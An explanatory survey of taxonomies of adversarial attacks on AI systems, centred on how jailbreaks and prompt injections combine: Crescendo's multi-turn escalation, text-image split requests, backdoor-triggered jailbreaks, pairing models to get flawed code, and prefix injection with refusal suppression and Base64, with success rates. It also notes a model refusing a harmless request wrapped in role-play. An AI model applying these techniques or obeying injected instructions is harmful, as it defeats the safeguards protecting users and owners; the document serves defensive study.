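# Taxonomies of adversarial attacks that combine and evolve over time

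## What are the standard categories of attack on AI systems?

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it give wrong answers, leak information, stop working, or produce something its owner has tried to block. The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. The attacks exploit the way AI systems learn from data, whereas ordinary hacking might involve stealing a password or exploiting a bug in a server. A taxonomy of attacks defines categories and the rules for placing each attack in them. Familiar categories include evasion, poisoning, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attackers can also combine several techniques in one attack, and revise an attack after a defence stops it.

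*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2. It covers attacks on two kinds of system. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does. Generative AI produces content such as text or images, and includes the large language models behind chatbots.

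### The basic attack types

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. For instance, black and white stickers on a road sign can make an image classifier mistake the sign for something else. The altered input is called an "adversarial example". An attacker who can see inside the model can find one by solving an optimisation problem. If f(x) is the label the model gives to an image x, and δ is a change to the image, the attacker looks for the smallest δ, measured by its length ‖δ‖, for which f(x + δ) is the label the attacker wants. The attacker chooses the changes using the model's gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel pushes the output one way or the other. Many attackers succeed without seeing inside the model or solving an optimisation problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial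 phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

A poisoning attack happens while the model is still learning. The attacker inserts or alters training data, or tampers with the model's parameters directly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself from its conversations with users, who poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Some poisoning degrades a model's overall performance. Targeted poisoning changes its answers on only a few chosen inputs, so it is much harder to notice because the usual measures of accuracy barely change.

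A backdoor is a form of poisoning that depends on a trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class. Language models can be backdoored in the same way, with a word or phrase as the trigger.

Privacy attacks extract information that the system should not reveal. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Training lowers a model's error, or "loss", on the examples it trains on, so one common method is to measure the loss on the record and guess "member" if it falls below a threshold, such as the average loss on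 training examples. Other privacy attacks reconstruct the training data or infer an overall property of it, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute.

Model extraction targets the model rather than the people described in its training data. A customer of a paid prediction service might send it many queries, record the answers, and use them to build a model that does roughly the same job. Vassilev and colleagues count this as a privacy attack too, because the owner wanted to keep the model's design and parameters confidential. According to the research they cite, attackers cannot extract an exact copy, but a partial result can still be valuable. One team recovered part of the internal structure of commercial language models using only queries.

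The remaining types are attacks on generative AI. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get past restrictions on what a model will output. For example, a user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, hoping it will answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Vassilev and colleagues give two explanations of why manual jailbreaks work. Sometimes the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse harmful requests, and the attacker exploits the conflict. In other cases the attacker puts the request in a form, such as an encoding or a less common language, that the model can understand but that its safety training did not cover.

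Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives both instructions and data as text, through the same channel, and cannot reliably distinguish them. An application's designer typically places instructions (the "system prompt") ahead of whatever the user types. In direct prompt injection, the user types text that overrides those instructions, for instance to make a shop's assistant reveal its confidential system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who has no direct contact with the model plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the model will later read. For example, an email could contain instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to forward the recipient's private messages to the attacker.

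Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection are easy to confuse. A jailbreak is defined by its purpose, getting past restrictions on output, while prompt injection is defined by its mechanism, mixing untrusted text with trusted instructions.

### What the attacker knows, and how often the attack works

The same type of attack can be easy or hard depending on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but defenders study white-box attacks to see how a system holds up against the strongest adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can only send inputs and look at the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

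Black-box attackers can't compute a model's gradients directly, but they can estimate them from repeated queries. Recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, craft a white-box attack on it, and try that attack on the real target. This often works because different models tend to have similar boundaries between classes. Freely downloadable language models make good substitutes for the same reason, and some jailbreaks that attackers optimise on them also work on commercial models.

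Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve its stated goal. Vassilev and colleagues give a similar figure for stealing system prompts, where a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset.

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success, what the attacker knew, and how many tries the attacker got. If each try works independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack with a 5% chance per try would then succeed at least once in 50 tries about 92% of the time. Real tries are not fully independent, so this is only a rough guide, but the same attack can have very different success rates depending on whether they are measured per try or over many tries. Vassilev and colleagues complain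 that results in the field are routinely impossible to compare because papers rely on different assumptions and methods.

### How NIST arranges the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by the answers to five questions:

1. What type of system is it, predictive or generative?
2. At what stage of the life cycle does the attack happen? The main division is between training and deployment.
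3. What is the attacker's goal?
4. What can the attacker control or access?
5. What does the attacker know?

The categories of attacker goals come mostly from traditional computer security. An availability attack stops other people from using the system, an integrity attack makes it produce the output the attacker wants, and a privacy attack exposes restricted information. Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how people use the system.

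Attackers' capabilities differ somewhat between predictive and generative AI. In both, an attacker might control the training data or the model's parameters, or simply have query access. Against predictive AI, the attacker might also control the inputs at deployment or the source code of the learning algorithm. The taxonomy lists separately whether the attacker can set the labels on poisoned examples. Against generative AI, the attacker might also have "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read.

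Together, the questions classify the malicious email as an indirect prompt injection aimed at breaching privacy. The target is a generative system, and the attack happens at deployment. The goal is a privacy breach because the attacker wants the victim's messages. The capability is resource control because the attacker can put an email in the inbox but does not use the assistant directly. If the attacker knows nothing about the model inside the assistant, the attack is black-box.

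The table gives the main placements in the scheme of Vassilev and colleagues.

| Attack | System | Stage | Goal | Main capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Predictive | Deployment | Integrity | Control of inputs, or query access |
| Data poisoning | Both | Training | Availability or integrity | Control of training data |
| Backdoor poisoning | Both | Training, with a trigger at deployment | Integrity; for generative AI also privacy or misuse | Control of training data, plus inputs that carry the trigger |
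| Membership inference | Both | Deployment | Privacy | Query access |
| Model extraction | Both | Deployment | Privacy | Query access |
| Jailbreak | Generative | Deployment | Misuse | Query access |
| Direct prompt injection | Generative | Deployment | Any of the four | Query access |
| Indirect prompt injection | Generative | Deployment | Availability, integrity or privacy | Resource control |

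NIST deliberately lists several types under more than one goal, because the same technique can serve different ends. Each type has an identifier, so prompt injection is NISTAML.018 wherever it appears. Besides the four goals, the index has a fifth heading for supply-chain attacks, in which a supplier of models or components passes on something malicious. The scheme leaves out conventional attacks on the computers that run an AI system. NIST has said it plans to update the report every year.

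Much of this structure is older than generative AI. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues first published a scheme in 2006 and extended it in *The security of machine learning* (2010). It sorts attacks along three axes, with two options on each, giving eight classes. The first axis is influence. A "causative" attack alters the training data, while an "exploratory" one exploits a model that has already been trained. The second is the security violation, which is either letting harmful inputs through (integrity) or blocking legitimate ones (availability). The third is specificity, which is whether the attacker is concerned with one particular input (targeted) or a broad class of them (indiscriminate). In the paper's running example, a spammer who disguises one message to get past a spam filter mounts an exploratory, integrity, targeted attack. One who feeds the filter misleading training emails so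 that it blocks most normal mail mounts a causative, availability, indiscriminate attack. The paper treats these attacks as a game between attacker and defender, in which the first axis determines the order of moves and the other two determine which errors are harmful. It also notes that each axis, especially specificity, is really a spectrum.

### What people use attack taxonomies for

One use of the categories is choosing tests. Barreno and colleagues describe security evaluation as a continual process: identify the classes of attack, measure how well the system resists each one, then strengthen the system. They used their own categories to design attacks on SpamBayes, a real spam filter. Language models now have separate public benchmarks for jailbreaks and for prompt injection against AI agents (systems that act through tools such as a web browser). NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides*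 (2026) list the taxonomy alongside Dioptra, a software platform for testing AI systems, and a set of security controls for agents and language models. This suggests that NIST sees them as parts of one toolkit, but it is weak evidence that testers work from the categories.

Defenders also use the categories to choose protections. Vassilev and colleagues pair each major class of attack with mitigations and their limits. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record, protects against membership inference. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model. A team that classified both threats only as "privacy" could easily choose the wrong defence.

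Taxonomies are also used to keep records of attacks. Hunt and Hansman (2005) designed a taxonomy of computer and network attacks for emergency response teams, who have to categorise a growing number of attacks every day. Howard and Longstaff wrote *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* to develop a vocabulary that different organisations could share. For AI, MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, records both real incidents and demonstrations by researchers. Shared terms matter here because communities use words differently. For example, machine learning researchers will often use "privacy attack" for what security engineers call a "breach of confidentiality".

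### What a taxonomy should satisfy

Computer security researchers had worked out what to ask of a taxonomy well before most of these attacks existed. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, needed one to make sense of 4,299 incident reports, and adopted six criteria from an earlier author, Amoroso. The categories should be:

- mutually exclusive, so that an attack in one category is not also in another;
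- exhaustive, so that every possible attack has a place;
- unambiguous, with definitions precise enough to leave no doubt about where an attack goes;
- repeatable, so that classifying the same attack again gives the same answer, whoever does it;
- accepted, meaning logical and intuitive enough for general approval;
- useful, in that they give insight into the field.

In the same year, Lindqvist and Jonsson's *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions* (1997) took up the last of these from the system owner's point of view. They wanted a scheme for incident reports, statistics, warning bulletins and intrusion detection, and based it on data from a realistic intrusion experiment. They introduced the concept of a "dimension" of classification and classified intrusions by both technique and result. Like the axes of Barreno and colleagues, these describe separate aspects of the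 same event.

Howard did not expect any taxonomy to meet all six criteria. He argued that a taxonomy approximates reality and will fall short somewhere, especially when the underlying records are vague, as his were. He conceded that his own two categories of attack, unauthorised access and unauthorised use, overlap, because someone who breaks into a computer to do something there is also using it without permission.

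## Why does one label per attack fail when attacks combine?

The overlap that Howard conceded came from how he drew his two categories, but even sharply defined categories overlap when an attacker combines techniques. If someone poisons a model's training data so that the model will later answer requests it should refuse, the attack is both a poisoning attack and a jailbreak.

A composite attack combines two or more techniques, called primitives. A taxonomy that gives each attack only one label has to leave out part of a composite. Whether this matters depends on what people use the label for.

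### Five ways to combine attacks

The simplest composite attack stacks several techniques in one prompt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out a standard for testing language models against jailbreaks, treats this as the usual case. Some primitives in its taxonomy transform the request, for instance by encoding the text. Others support the request without containing it, for instance by giving the model a persona or inventing earlier exchanges in which the model complied. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that supervise language models, used a tool that can layer several primitives from a library of 148 in one prompt. These include wrapping the request in a fictional world, asking for the answer as a past-tense narration and adding distracting text.

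An attacker can instead spread the steps over a conversation. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes an attack called Crescendo, which begins with a harmless general question about the topic. In later messages, the attacker refers to the model's answers and asks for something slightly closer to the forbidden content. The researchers compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" tactic, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. They tried Crescendo by hand on seven chat systems and models, with ten tasks and at most four attempts per task, and it worked in almost every case. Crescendo is an attack chain, because each step makes the next one possible. It is also adaptive, because the attacker words each message in response to the last answer.

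The parts of an attack can also arrive through different channels. *Jailbreak in pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) splits a harmful request between a text and an image. The text is a vague question that doesn't name its subject, and the image supplies the subject while looking harmless to a person. The attacker makes the image using the model's image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. If I(x) is the embedding of image x, and h is the embedding of some harmful content, the attacker adjusts x to minimize the distance ‖I(x) − h‖. The language model receives only the embedding, so it treats the harmful content as the subject of the question. The attacker needs access to the encoder, which is often public, but not to the language model. In tests that sent 6,400 queries to two openly available models, the attacks with image-based triggers succeeded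 about 85–87% of the time.

Other composite attacks have parts that are far apart in time. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys attacks on models that take images, audio or video as well as text. One of these attacks, by Tao and colleagues, plants a backdoor during training and uses it to jailbreak the model after deployment. The survey gives a success rate of 83.5% for one of Tao and colleagues' jailbreak prompts.

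Finally, an attacker can split a harmful task between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that often complies. In one experiment, they sought working code with a deliberate security flaw. The capable model wrote secure code for an ordinary programming task, and the weaker model then added the flaw. They tested 300 combinations of task and flaw, with GPT-4 as the judge. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Llama 2 70B alone managed about 3%, even when it did the task in the same two steps, and Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded. The two-step comparison shows that most of the gain came from using two models, not just from dividing up the task.

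These ways of combining attacks also overlap. For example, Russinovich and colleagues used Crescendo to get a forbidden text and then asked the model for an image to go with it.

### The argument against single labels

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Defenders use an attack's category to work out which protection applies.
2. A composite attack gets past several protections.
3. A single category therefore hides at least one of the protections that failed.

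Surveys of the field link types of attack to defences. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists data cleaning as a main defence against poisoning, and output filters and adversarial training (training the model on examples of attacks) as main defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues pair poisoning with methods for finding suspicious training examples, and prompt injection with methods for keeping instructions separate from data. A team will therefore tend to look at the deployed model if it files an attack under "jailbreak", and at the training data if it files the same attack under "poisoning".

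The next table sets out which protections are relevant to each of the five examples.

| Way of combining | Example | Protections involved |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked in one prompt | An encoded request inside a role-play | Filters that look for harmful wording; safety training |
| Spread over a conversation | Crescendo, by Russinovich and colleagues | Filters that check one prompt at a time; safety training |
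| Split between text and image | The vague question and altered picture of Shayegani and colleagues | Safety training on text; checks on images |
| Planted in training, triggered later | The jailbreak backdoor in the survey by Jain and colleagues | Screening of training data; safety training |
| Split between models | The flawed code of Jones and colleagues | No protection of the capable model fails; the weaker model has weak refusals |

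The table mostly supports the claim that combined attacks get past several protections, but the claim is too strong. Jones and colleagues stress that their attacker never circumvents the models' safety mechanisms. The capable model only writes secure code, which it has no reason to refuse. The attack works because no protection covers the two models together.

Stacked prompts can also fall short of the claim. Two encodings in one prompt might both target the same filter. Sometimes one technique erases another, leaving only one in the finished prompt. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied pairs of simple techniques in sequence and checked for this, and most pairs did no better than a single technique. A more defensible premise is that more than one protection is *relevant* to most composites, whether or not each one fails.

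Recording the relevant protections would also show which ones worked. In one of the Crescendo tests, Gemini Pro's safety training failed to prevent the forbidden answer, but a separate output filter then reacted to it. "Jailbreak" is a correct label for the attack, but it doesn't distinguish this case from one in which both protections failed.

If an attack has to get past both a filter and the safety training, strengthening either one will stop it, so a label that names only one can be enough for stopping that particular attack. But the protection the label leaves out might be easier to fix. If the defender ignores it, it also stays weak, and another attacker can combine the technique that gets past it with something new. In the backdoor example, a team that only adds an output filter still has a model with a backdoor in it.

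The conclusion also assumes that each category has a single protection, but Chen and colleagues link jailbreaks to two. A defender who looks up "jailbreak" will find both protections listed for the whole category, though each may stop different jailbreaks.

The label "jailbreak" covers both single-message attacks and the multi-turn attack Crescendo, so a defender who had only that label would have no reason to expect different results from them. Yet the results differed against "circuit breakers", a form of safety training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. In earlier tests, circuit breakers cut the success rate of various single-message attacks that were not used in training to 3.8% on average. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that Crescendo got past both the circuit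 breakers and the model's ordinary refusals. The researchers ran 20 automated Crescendo attacks per model on each of ten harmful objectives, with up to ten turns per attack. The automated judge sometimes misjudged success, so they also carried out five of the attacks by hand.

### Filing each attack by its primary objective

The most common fix is to classify each attack by only one of its parts. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks often have several objectives and combine several techniques, but they assign each attack to one of four families by its *primary* objective: integrity attacks, which make the model's output wrong; safety and jailbreak attacks; control and injection attacks; and poisoning and backdoor attacks.

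This rule usefully groups attacks that cause the same kind of failure, however the attacker causes it. An instruction hidden in a picture and one hidden in a sound recording are both injection attacks, whereas a taxonomy based on input type would separate them. The rule also gives nearly every attack exactly one category.

A single label omits the steps that lead to the attack's objective. Jain and colleagues note that attackers often use a slightly altered image, normally an integrity attack, to achieve a jailbreak. Under their rule, the whole attack is labeled a jailbreak, with no mention of the altered image. A defender couldn't tell from the label that the image encoder needs attention.

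The rule is also hard to apply to combined attacks. The survey reports 20 works on integrity, 21 on safety, 14 on control and 11 on poisoning. These add up to 66 rather than the actual 65 because the survey counts the backdoor attack by Tao and colleagues under both safety and poisoning. The overlap probably arises because the families use different criteria. Integrity, safety and control describe what the attacker achieves, while poisoning describes when the attacker acts, so a backdoor meant for jailbreaking fits both safety and poisoning.

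*Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this difficulty by treating a backdoor as a technique that can serve various objectives. It uses the same four objectives as NIST. The backdoor for jailbreaking would have the single objective of misuse, but a defender couldn't tell from that objective that the training data needs checking.

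Jain and colleagues place the attack by Shayegani and colleagues in two different categories. They discuss it under integrity, because it manipulates the model's internal representation of an image, but list it under safety in their table of attacks by attacker knowledge. Safety fits their definitions better, since the purpose of the attack is to get prohibited content. The choice affects which defences a reader will find. For integrity attacks, the survey recommends measures such as making the image encoder more robust, while for jailbreaks it recommends better handling of context and instructions. Both could help here. The survey notes that a stronger encoder gives partial protection when the failure starts in the encoder's embeddings, as it does in this attack.

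Besides the family labels, Jain and colleagues provide separate tables that match types of attack with the underlying weaknesses they exploit, often listing two or three weaknesses for one type. These tables make the survey much more useful to a defender because they add the information that a single label leaves out.

### Adding a category for hybrids

Another repair is to keep the existing categories and add one for attacks that don't fit. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, sort jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Two of these weaknesses, gaps in safety training and conflicts between training goals, are the ones Vassilev and colleagues use to explain manual jailbreaks. The third is a lack of robustness, where the model had so little training on some harmful requests that slightly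 reworded versions get through. A fourth category, "mixed attacks", covers attacks that use techniques from at least two of these groups.

A defender who reads "mixed" learns that the attack has more than one part, but not which parts. With three basic categories this is easy to fix, because there are only four possible mixtures (three pairs, and all three together). In general, n basic categories have 2ⁿ − n − 1 mixtures of two or more, so four categories have 11 mixtures and eight have 247. A "mixed" category is therefore manageable only when the taxonomy is very coarse.

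Longer lists of attacks often have entries that work in a similar way. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) lists fifty attacks and scores the risk that each poses to schools and universities. It rates "multi-step jailbreak", among others, as critical. The name shows that the attack has several steps, but not what they are.

Their list also has entries for "cross-modal" attacks, which exploit the interaction between types of input, and "adversarial image" attacks, which use subtly altered pictures. They rate cross-modal attacks as medium in sophistication and adversarial image attacks as high. The attack by Shayegani and colleagues seems to fit both descriptions, so its rating would depend on which entry the person classifying it chose.

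### Giving every combination its own category

A taxonomy could avoid vague hybrid entries by giving each combination its own category. Each label would then be complete, but the number of categories would grow very quickly.

Bugnot and colleagues tested every ordered pair of different primitives from a set of 12. Order matters because encoding a text and then translating it gives a different result from translating it and then encoding it. There are 12 × 11 = 132 such pairs, and adding a third primitive gives 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ordered triples. In general, n primitives give n!/(n − k)! ordered sequences of k different primitives. If an attack could use any number of the 12 primitives, each at most once, there would be about 1.3 billion sequences.

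Ignoring the order of primitives reduces the number of combinations, but still leaves too many to give each its own label. Twelve primitives have 66 unordered pairs and 220 unordered triples. The 148 primitives in the *BELLS-O* library have 10,878 unordered pairs. Of these primitives, 73 change how a request is framed and 75 change how it is expressed, so requiring one of each would still leave 5,475 pairs. *BELLS-O* tested 843 configurations in total, including single primitives and combinations of more than two.

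These figures don't include differences in wording or settings either. *AI Security Leaderboard* uses "variant" to mean a composite with all of those details fixed. Putting the same request into two data formats gives two variants of the same composite.

A taxonomy doesn't need a category for a combination that no one has ever used, and many combinations don't work, so the numbers above are an upper limit on what defenders would need. But someone has to test the combinations to find out which ones matter, and Bugnot and colleagues found that the answer varied from model to model. The list would also need constant additions. Adding a thirteenth primitive to their twelve would create 24 new ordered pairs and 396 new ordered triples, while a taxonomy that recorded the primitives separately would need one new entry.

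### When a single label is enough

Single labels still have the important advantage that people can apply them consistently, because it is easier to agree on one judgement than on several. Howard wanted classifications to be repeatable, and a fuller description of an attack is less useful if other people would describe the same attack differently. If two people agree 90% of the time on any one question about an attack, and their disagreements are independent, they will give the same answers to four such questions only about 66% of the time.

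A single label also works well when the question has a single answer. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) combined each of 28,000 simple harmful prompts with every tactic in a collection of jailbreaks. Six language models labelled each simple prompt by what it requested, and taking the majority answer produced 14 categories. The label describes the request and not the tactic, so it stays correct whichever tactic is added. A majority vote can still hide disagreement between the labellers.

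Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that labelling attacks by objective helps security teams prioritize attacks by potential harm and connect incidents with the same purpose. A hospital worried mainly about leaked patient records, for example, has good reason to look at all privacy attacks together before considering how each one works.

Single labels also work for counting research papers. Jain and colleagues' totals show that about twice as many of the works they cover concern safety as concern training, and one double entry among 65 works barely affects this ratio. The totals can't show how many of the 21 safety works depend on an altered image, because the primary-objective rule removes that information. For input types, the survey uses overlapping counts, with 58 works involving images or video and 9 involving audio. Some works appear in both counts, which causes no confusion.

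## Are combined attacks stronger than their parts?

If combining techniques usually made an attack stronger, a taxonomy could use the number of techniques in an attack as a rough measure of its danger. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), annotators gave most attack conversations more than one technique label. But attackers might combine techniques because they don't know which one will work, so the popularity of combinations is weak evidence that they are stronger.

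Bugnot and colleagues tested whether combined attacks are stronger, using the twelve primitives and 132 ordered pairs mentioned earlier. The primitives include translating a request, encrypting it, disguising its words with stray symbols, placing it in a fictional story, and "gaslighting", which means feeding the model false information. A language model rewrites each request. For a pair, it rewrites the request p with the first technique, M₁, and then rewrites the result with the second, M₂, to produce M₂(M₁(p)). The researchers used 520 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model.

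A pair had to pass two tests:

1. Completeness: both transformations survive in the final prompt. Separate classifiers look for traces of each technique.
2. Validity: the pair succeeds more often than the better of its two techniques does alone. In symbols, ASR(M₁, M₂) > max(ASR(M₁), ASR(M₂)), where ASR is the attack success rate.

An answer counted as a success only if one classifier judged it unsafe and another judged that it did what the original request asked.

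Between 5% and 14% of the 132 ordered pairs (about 7 to 18) passed both tests, depending on the model. Different pairs passed on different models. For example, gaslighting followed by a set of examples that steer the model towards a harmful answer passed on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not on GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers report that no pair consistently improved the success rate on all three.

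### What the validity test leaves out

In an invented example, technique A succeeds on 20% of requests, technique B on 30%, and the two combined on 35%. The combination passes the validity test because 35% is more than 30%. But if the techniques' successes are independent, the attacker would do better to send A and B as two separate prompts, because the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44%.

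The 44% assumes that A and B succeed independently. If B works on every request that A works on, trying both gives only 30%, and the pair is better. If A and B never work on the same request, trying both gives 50%. The validity test can't distinguish these cases because it compares only overall rates. To tell them apart, researchers would need to report which attacks worked on each request.

The right comparison also depends on whether the attacker can retry. An attacker who expects to lose their account after one failed attempt would prefer the pair, which needs only one message. If the attacker can retry freely, the pair helps only if it gets answers that neither technique gets alone.

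### Interference and order

Most pairs failed because the techniques interfered with each other. In the simplest kind of interference, only one technique remains after the rewriting. When the first technique disguised the text with symbols, most pairs produced no complete prompts. According to Bugnot and colleagues, the altered characters interfered with the second technique. Gaslighting was much more compatible with other techniques, and pairs that included it produced complete prompts for about 420 of the 520 requests on average.

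The order in which techniques are combined matters partly because some of them need readable text. Encrypting a request and then paraphrasing it tends to lose one of the two changes, because scrambled text is hard to paraphrase. Paraphrasing first should avoid the problem, since encryption works on any text.

Techniques can also interfere with each other when both remain intact in the prompt. The researchers combined direct prompt injection with symbols, translation, encryption or paraphrasing. Both changes remained intact in about 338 prompts per pair, but the attacks succeeded only 0.76% of the time on average. Translation alone succeeded 24.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so adding the injection probably made translation much less effective on that model.

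A strong technique can hide the fact that its partner contributes nothing. The fictional story succeeded on 63.1% of requests to DeepSeek, 69.9% to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 46.6% to GPT-4 Turbo, while no other technique exceeded 24.4% on any model. Adding a story after a weaker technique raised that technique's success rate considerably, but according to the paper's text, these pairs consistently did worse than the story alone. Putting the story first generally lowered the success rate further.

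One of the paper's tables marks gaslighting followed by a story as a gain on all three models, which contradicts the paper's statement about stories and its finding that no pair helped on every model. The table's caption refers to the baselines of both techniques, though the table might compare the pair only with gaslighting. It is therefore unclear whether the strongest primitive ever benefits from being combined with another.

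### How reliable is the 5–14% figure?

The researchers measured each pair only on prompts that still contained both techniques after rewriting, but measured single techniques on all 520 prompts. This could make pairs look more effective than they are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rewriting preserves a technique half the time, and that the technique works on 40% of requests when it is preserved and never otherwise. Its success rate alone is 20%. A pair that includes it could score 40% on the prompts containing both techniques even if the second technique did nothing. A fairer test would compare the pair and its parts on the same requests.

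The validity test also requires no minimum margin or statistical significance, so a pair passes however small its advantage. For a technique that succeeds 10% of the time, chance alone produces a typical error of about 1.3 percentage points over 520 prompts and about 2.6 points over 134. A pair that was really no better than its best part would still come out ahead roughly half the time, so some of the pairs that passed probably did so by chance.

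Another choice lowers the figure. For each model, the researchers discarded every pair whose number of complete prompts was below the median, which was 134 for DeepSeek, so at most about half of the pairs could pass, however well the discarded pairs worked. Of the pairs that remained, roughly 10–28% passed. The paper also presents the fact that about half the pairs survived as a finding about persistence, but a cut at the median always keeps about half.

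The completeness test also makes errors. On 266 prompts that the researchers labelled by hand, the classifiers were right about 92% of the time on average. If their errors are independent, they will judge both techniques in a pair correctly only about 84% of the time.

The figure is limited evidence about current models because of the targets tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from March 2023, and the researchers avoided models with strict safeguards because those might have blocked every weak technique and left nothing to compare. They also combined techniques without feedback from the target. They describe their result as a lower bound on the threat, since a skilled attacker would choose combinations more carefully.

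### Combinations chosen by hand

Earlier researchers who chose which attacks to combine found much larger gains. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested attacks on 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and labelled the answers by hand. Their first combination has three parts. Prefix injection tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, refusal suppression forbids the usual wording of a refusal, and the third part puts the request and the answer in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. A second combination adds a restriction on writing style, and a third also asks for website content in a particular format.

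| Attack | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| First combination (all three) | 56% | 66% |
| Second combination | 69% | 84% |
| Third combination | 94% | 81% |

The first combination easily passes the validity test on both models, but the stricter comparison gives a mixed result. If the three parts were independent, trying them separately would succeed about 61% of the time on GPT-4, slightly more than the combination's 56%. On Claude v1.3, it would succeed about 48% of the time, well below the combination's 66%. With 32 prompts, each one accounts for about three percentage points, so the small gap on GPT-4 could be chance.

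Base64 is a clearer case of techniques reinforcing each other. Encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4, and encoding only the answer succeeded 6% of the time. Doing both succeeded 34% of the time, compared with about 14% for two independent attempts. On Claude v1.3, the two techniques succeeded 0% and 3% of the time separately, and 38% together. Wei and colleagues suggest this happens because a model writes its answer piece by piece, and what it has written so far affects whether it goes on to refuse. Encoding the request gets it past the safety training, and encoding the answer seems to make the model less likely to refuse partway through.

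Adding more parts didn't always help. On a larger set of 317 prompts, the third combination did better than the second on GPT-4 (93% against 86%), but not on Claude v1.3 (87% against 89%, a difference within the margin of error).

The larger set also tests the assumption of independence. On Claude v1.3, at least one of these two combinations worked on 99% of the prompts, almost exactly the rate expected if their failures were independent. They mostly failed on different prompts, even though one contains all the parts of the other. On GPT-4, the two combinations and a popular role-play prompt called AIM worked on 93%, 86% and 86% of the prompts. If their failures were independent, at least one would have worked on 99.9% of the prompts, but the actual figure was 96%, so some requests were evidently hard for all three.

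A combination that works on one model can also fail completely on another. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't decode Base64, so combinations that relied on it failed. AIM, which Wei and colleagues also count as a combination, succeeded on 97% of the 32 prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to refuse role-play attacks and even refused a harmless request inside one, so the role-play alone was enough to make AIM fail.

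Two differences probably explain why these combinations did so much better than most of the pairs Bugnot and colleagues tested. First, Wei and colleagues chose parts that exploit different weaknesses. The prefix and the ban on refusals exploit the conflict between training goals, while Base64 exploits a gap in safety training. Second, they combined the parts in a fixed design, so no automatic rewriting could damage them.

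### Do newer models change the picture?

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested three techniques together on gpt-oss-20b, a more recent OpenAI model: a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. They report that the success rate rose from 14.3% for a single technique to 71.4% for all three. They argue that the extra tasks overload the model and leave it less capacity to judge safety.

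The evidence for this is thin. The two rates correspond to one and five of seven categories of harmful request, and a standard exact test would put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at about one in ten. The contrasting table and the confidence rating together succeeded in five categories, and adding the persona did not change that. If overload were the whole explanation, a third task should have helped. The paper gives no results for the persona or the confidence rating alone, so its results don't show whether the best pair is stronger than both of its parts.

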